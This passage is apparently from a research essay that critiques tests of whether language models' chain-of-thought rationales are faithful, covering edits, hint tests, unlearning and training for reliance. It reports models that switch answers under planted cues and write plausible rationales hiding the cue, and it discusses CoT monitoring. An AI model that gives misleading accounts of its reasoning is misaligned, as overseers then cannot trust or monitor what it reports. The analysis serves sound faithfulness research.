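Only the 0.616 is significantly above chance. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed rationales, the easiest to produce, are a poor substitute for the unfaithful rationales that people find, and that hinted rationales can be a better one.

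The case against instructed rationales is strongest for wrong answers, where they did worse than chance in Llama and the hinted ones did better. On right answers, instructed and hinted rationales scored almost the same in Llama, and neither result was significant. Only 26 of Llama's annotated rationales with right answers were unfaithful, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest similarity. For Qwen, hinted rationales from maths problems didn't transfer, though an exploratory test with hinted logic questions found a weak effect (0.553).

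The hinted set isn't pure either. When Angdembay and colleagues asked Llama the same questions again without the hint, it solved 59% of them. The model could often have reached X without help, so a switch after the hint doesn't prove that the hint caused it. The step-removal score was also in the wrong direction here (0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen). But the faithful rationales all came from problems the model had solved without the hint, which would make their answers more stable anyway.

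An instructed rationale is a fair sample of what a model writes when someone gives it an answer and asks for a justification. It is therefore a reasonable first trial for a new test, and a direct one if the concern is models that justify other people's decisions. Success on such rationales doesn't show that the test will detect a model that chooses an answer by itself and then argues for it. The transfer results also concern classifiers that read activations, so they don't show how instructed rationales would score under truncation or inserted mistakes. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same edits on instructed, hinted and annotated rationales from one model, matched for difficulty.

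## What a changed or unchanged answer shows

Every test that edits a rationale ends with the same kind of observation: the answer changed, or it didn't. Calling the rationale faithful or unfaithful on that basis takes several more premises. Written out, the argument from an unchanged answer is:

1. The experimenter changed the rationale, and the answer stayed the same.
2. So the rationale had no influence on the answer.
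3. So the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the rationale, which makes the rationale post-hoc.
4. So the rationale doesn't describe how the model reached the answer, which makes it unfaithful.

The argument from a changed answer is shorter:

1. The experimenter changed the rationale, and the answer changed too.
2. So the answer depended on the rationale.
3. So the model reached the answer by the reasoning in the rationale, which makes it faithful.

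Even after reruns and control edits have ruled out noise, both arguments have gaps, as a few simple cases show.

### When the answer stays the same

A model asked to add 17 and 25 writes "10 + 20 = 30, 7 + 5 = 12, 30 + 12 = 42" and answers 42. It can also do this sum without writing anything, so it still answers 42 when the experimenter deletes the steps. The steps may still have influenced the answer in the original run. That answer was *overdetermined*, meaning that the written steps and the internal calculation were each enough to produce it.

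If the model gives the same answer after the written steps of a sum are deleted, it didn't need those steps. The deletion can't show whether the model used the steps or an internal calculation when both were available, because editing the text leaves the internal calculation intact. Giving the model a sum too long to do internally would remove this ambiguity, but only for the longer sum.

A rationale could accurately describe a model's reasoning even if it had no influence on the answer. Suppose a model is asked, "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" It might retrieve 35, add 93 and get 128 before it writes anything. If it then writes "Mozart died at 35, and 35 + 93 = 128", it is accurately reporting reasoning it has already finished. The answer might stay the same however that sentence is edited, even though the original sentence was accurate.

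Lanham and colleagues allow for such cases. They test anyway because post-hoc reasoning doesn't change the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. This is sensible, since truncation would have given the same result if the model had remembered 128 from its training data and made up the derivation afterwards. An unchanged answer removes one reason to trust the rationale, but it isn't a reason to think the rationale false.

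In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues more broadly that the tests check for a simple causal chain, question → rationale → answer, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful rationale. A rationale can be faithful without this chain if the same internal reasoning produces both the rationale and the answer, as in the Mozart case. The chain can also hold when the rationale is unfaithful, since the answer could depend on a message hidden in the rationale's wording instead of on its visible argument.

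The post also questions whether the chain is desirable. Suppose someone asks you which language people in Paris mostly speak, and a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then lets you finish the sentence yourself. You can either say "Italian", which is false, or contradict yourself by giving the true answer, "French". Most honest people would probably say "French", and a test with inserted mistakes would count this as ignoring the rationale.

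This is a strong objection to treating inserted mistakes as a test of honesty. It is weaker against truncation, which adds no false words to the text and so creates no conflict between truth and consistency. A model that answers "French" without a rationale doesn't need one to reach that answer, which brings back the problem of overdetermination. The Paris result also helps anyone predicting the model's behavior, since it shows that the answer won't always follow from the text.

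According to nostalgebraist, research on model internals has the same difficulty. When researchers alter one component, later components often compensate, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. They treat it as an annoying complication, not as proof that the altered component did nothing.

### When the answer changes

As in the right triangle example, an answer can depend on a rationale that leaves out the hint that led the model to that answer. Suppose a prompt includes the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and a model that would otherwise have answered C writes a paragraph in favor of B without mentioning the professor. Editing the paragraph may well change the answer, but someone who reads it to find out why the model chose B won't learn that the remark about the professor made the difference.

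A model's answer might also follow whatever text comes just before it. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model trained to write a rationale before deciding where to go, based on camera images from underground car parks. In one experiment, they replaced the rationale for every image with the same text, which reports a right-turn exit sign and ends "Navigation decision: turn right." In another, they kept the model's own rationale for each image but reversed the direction words.

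They scored the decisions by F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. In a second task, the model had to plot a path to a target such as a parked car, and the error is the average distance between the predicted and correct points. (The fixed text for that task describes a silver SUV on the right.)

| Condition | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own rationale | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
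| Fixed rationale | 11.84 | 2.00 m |
| Own rationale, directions reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 m |
| Model trained without rationales | 73.49 | 1.82 m |
| Model trained to decide first and explain afterwards | 74.50 | 1.80 m |

The drop from 72.14 to 11.84 shows that the text before the decision can control it. Lin and colleagues mostly keep to that claim. They write that the content of a rationale "can materially alter policy behavior" when it comes between observation and action, and that it need not be the only source of the decision. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, calling the rationale an "active causal controller rather than a passive explanation". That general description doesn't fit the path results, where replacing the text raised the error by less than a fifth of a meter.

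They also argue that reversing the directions rules out simple word matching and shows that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning. I don't think it does, because the reversed rationale still states a decision that the model can copy. In their printed example, "the navigation decision is to turn left" becomes "the navigation decision is to turn right", but the text still says that the decision is based on a left-turn elevator sign. A model that inferred the direction from the described scene would have good reason to turn left. The collapse to 16.80 is what I would expect from a model that copies the stated decision.

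The paper mentions controls with random and irrelevant text but reports no results for them. A better test could use the paper's second version of the training rationales, which describes the signs and the permitted turns without stating a decision, at least in the printed example. A model trained on this version scored 73.85. An experimenter could change the right-turn sign in such a rationale to a left-turn sign and see whether the decision changes to match. If it did, the model would be using the evidence in the text and not just a stated conclusion.

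Even that result would be a finding about text the experimenter had inserted. In an ordinary run, the model writes the rationale itself after processing the image. It could settle on turning right because the road curves that way, write a rationale about an exit sign, and then take "turn right" from its own text. Editing the text would then change the decision every time, even though the model's rationale gave the wrong reason. This is plausible because the model trained without rationales shows that the same architecture can turn an image directly into a decision.

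Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They don't intend a changed answer as proof of faithfulness, and they point out that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

### Self-consistency and the case for reliance

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to the noise test also applies to rationale edits. A test based only on outputs can't reveal the process inside the model, so it can at most measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether the outputs fit together. nostalgebraist agrees and adds that nobody knows how a language model actually reaches a conclusion, so there is nothing to compare the rationale with.

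Suppose two models are asked for 24% of 30%. One multiplies and the other looks up the product in a stored table, but they give identical outputs for every question and every edited rationale. Both write "I multiplied 24% by 30%", which is true only of the first. No test based on outputs could tell the two models apart.

This is convincing as an argument about faithfulness, but "self-consistency" is too weak a term for what rationale edits measure. The experimenter changes text from which the model computes its answer. If the answer changes by more than noise, the text influenced it, regardless of the model's internal process. The objection therefore undermines only the step from reliance to faithfulness, not claims about reliance itself. Output tests can also refute some rationales without knowledge of the model's internals. If the answer depends on a certain number according to a rationale,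 but changing that number in both the question and the rationale never affects the answer, the rationale is wrong about this model.

Others accept the gap and argue that reliance is the best thing to measure in practice. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a rationale faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. They say that "a simple operational test follows", which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes predictably. They also note that outside researchers usually can't see the internals of the leading models, so they can test only the visible text.

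The test doesn't strictly follow from the definition, because the definition concerns information and the test concerns text. In the Mozart case, the rationale reflects the information that the model relied on (35, then 128), but the model didn't rely on the rationale itself. Nwadike and colleagues draw modest conclusions from the test. If editing the rationale doesn't change the answer, they call the rationale weak evidence about the computation. If it does, they call a connection more plausible. Neither claim requires the full arguments at the start of this section.

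Their theoretical case for written reasoning also shows that reliance is most informative on problems with many dependent steps. The model has a fixed number of layers, which also limits what filler text can do, so on these problems the intermediate results have to pass through the text. A model that can't get from the first step to the tenth internally has to use what it wrote for the ninth, so the text it relies on is likely to record part of the actual computation. A commenter on *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful* makes the related point that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, while reasoning with many dependent steps would have to appear in the rationale.

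Reliance is therefore better evidence of faithfulness when the task is hard for the model, but it still isn't conclusive. Recent models can do more without written reasoning than earlier ones, as the experiments with filler text showed. And even when a long derivation is necessary for the answer, a hint may have determined one of its steps.

### Tests that change the question and read the rationale

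In other tests, the experimenter plants a cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. Models often changed their answer to match the cue and wrote a plausible rationale that didn't mention the cue. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues introduced the word-insertion test that Siegel and colleagues later revised.

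These tests partly avoid the self-consistency objection. The experimenter doesn't know the whole process, but does know one factor that affected the answer, because the model answered differently without it. But calling the rationale unfaithful for omitting that factor assumes that a faithful rationale mentions every such cause. nostalgebraist considers this an odd standard, since people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, including some they aren't aware of. That point is fair in general, but it is less reassuring when the missing factor is the one the reader most needs to know about, such as a person's race or a user's opinion.

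In the hint test by Turpin and colleagues, the rationales changed along with the answers, since the models wrote arguments for whatever the cue suggested. The cue could therefore have acted entirely through the rationale, so the changed answers do not show that the models failed to rely on it. If the cue did act this way, a model would fail the hint test and do very well on a test that edits the rationale. nostalgebraist at first took the experiment to show that the answer varied while the rationale stayed about the same, so that something other than the rationale must have determined the answer. In a later note in the post, nostalgebraist withdrew this account as confused.

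Zaman and Srivastava looked for this kind of disagreement. They used three hints: the remark about a Stanford professor, an answer given in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. Each hint pointed to an option the model had not chosen before, and they kept the cases in which the model switched to it. In every combination of three small models, three datasets and three hints, at least 80% of the rationales in these cases did not mention the hint.

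They then applied two other tests to the rationales that had failed:

| Test | What the experimenter changes | The rationale counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The question, by adding a hint | It mentions the hint |
| Filler | The rationale, by replacing it with "..." | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | The model's weights, to make it unlearn one step of the rationale | The answer without a rationale changes for at least one step |

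With filler, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases in the small models and up to 72% in two larger ones. With unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B passed in at least half of the cases on every dataset and with every hint. Gemma-3-4B did better with filler and worse with unlearning. Whether a rationale is judged faithful can thus depend on which test the experimenter ran.

The unlearning test can only be run when the model gives the same answer with and without its rationale, which is exactly when the other editing tests can't tell whether the model relies on the rationale's content. Suppose a model answers the Mozart question correctly without writing anything. Deleting the rationale doesn't change the answer, but the experimenter can make the model unlearn that Mozart died at 35 and ask again. If the answer changes, the model was using that fact from the rationale, even though it didn't need to write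 it down.

However, a rationale can pass either of two tests, and both are rather generous. If the model needs the rationale, replacing it with filler will usually change the answer. Otherwise, the rationale qualifies for the unlearning test, which it passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning a step disturbed the model enough to change its answer 10% of the time, regardless of the step's content, a six-step rationale would pass by accident 47% of the time. The method includes a constraint to limit such side effects, but a control that unlearns unrelated sentences would be more convincing.

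Zaman and Srivastava also used mediation analysis to measure how much of the hint's effect passed through the rationale. To measure this indirect effect, they left out the hint but gave the model the rationale it had written when the hint was present.

For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the professor. Some effect was expected, as in the similar experiment by Macar and colleagues, because the sample contained only cases in which the model had chosen the hinted answer. Many of the rationales presumably state that answer, and a model that copies a stated answer would show a large indirect effect. Still, the result shows that a rationale can affect the answer by passing on the influence of a hint it never mentions.

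Both verdicts can be right about the same rationale, because an answer can depend on a rationale that omits a decisive cause. Zaman and Srivastava call the omission incompleteness and reserve "unfaithful" for rationales that don't match the model's reasoning. Much of the dispute is about which word to use, and existing definitions don't settle it. If a hint acts entirely through the rationale, the rationale even counts as complete under the definition that Jia and colleagues use, because the question adds nothing to it, even though nobody could learn about the hint from reading the rationale.

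Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k rationales would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from leaving things out of a short text. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k if the model sometimes mentions the hint. If every rationale had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 rationales would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time. A user normally sees only one rationale, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

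For the small models, drawing more samples barely helped with the metadata and black-square hints. The paper takes this contrast as evidence against a purely random process, but a random process with a much lower chance of mentioning the hint in each rationale would give similar results. If that chance were 0.5%, only about 8% of sets of 16 rationales would contain a mention.

The language model that judged whether a rationale mentioned the hint agreed with human annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Most of the mentions it reported weren't real, and it missed most of the real ones. These figures imply about 116 real mentions for every 100 reported, so the overall rate may be roughly right even though the labels on individual rationales are poor. The filler and unlearning results held up among rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

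Planted hints may also be unrepresentative of ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses realistic prompts without an artificial bias and reports lower but still notable rates of unfaithful answers to pairs of questions: 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) sets aside the dispute over definitions and suggests that rationales might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. A rationale could be informative enough for monitoring even if it omits a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion.

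### Training for a higher score

Developers who want a model to rely on its rationale can train it to do so. Nwadike and colleagues describe an early example, PINTO, a 2022 method by Wang and colleagues that penalizes a model when its predictions change little when the rationale is altered. The aim is to prevent rationales that don't affect the prediction.

A model can avoid such a penalty in at least two ways. It can derive its answer from the argument in the rationale. Or, if it writes the rationale itself, it can choose an answer from the question, state that answer in the rationale, and copy it. Both make the answer sensitive to the text, and the second may be easier to learn on questions the model can already answer. The penalty depends on how the answer responds to edits, so it doesn't distinguish true reasons from false ones. On easy questions, it can even train a model to follow false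 statements, by rewarding it for saying "Italian" after a false sentence about France.

In the driving study, Lin and colleagues replaced rationales with meaningless padding and measured how much the log-probability of the correct decision fell. It fell by 1.81 on average in the model trained to reason first, making the correct decision about six times less likely (in the geometric mean). It fell by only 0.31, a factor of about 1.4, in a model that saw half of its training examples with the decision first. The training rationales had the same content, and the two models' F1 scores were almost equal when they reasoned first (72.14 and 71.71). Putting the decision first in half of the examples made the model rely less on its rationales, but there is no obvious reason why it should have made them more or less true.

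Prompting can also raise the score. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues prompted an early Claude model to break questions into simpler ones. It split the question of whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch into subquestions about what kind of animal he is, the size of a Great Dane and the size of the pouch. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers the subquestions in one continuous text. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then receives all the answers together.

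| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness but lost about four points of accuracy. A misleading suggestion in the original question also can't directly affect subanswers written in another context, an advantage that doesn't come from sensitivity to edits. The suggestion could still affect which subquestions the model asks or how it combines the answers.

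Chain-of-thought decomposition made the model three times as sensitive to inserted mistakes as ordinary reasoning did, but the biasing cue also lowered its accuracy more (16.0 points instead of 11.3). Part of the added sensitivity may come from the format. In the printed example, the ordinary rationale states the answer "No", while the decomposed one ends with the size of the pouch and leaves the conclusion for later. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the three measures into a single faithfulness score, which hides the conflicting results for this method. Developers who train or prompt for sensitivity to edits should therefore report a hint test separately and check whether the rationales mention the hint when it changes the answer.
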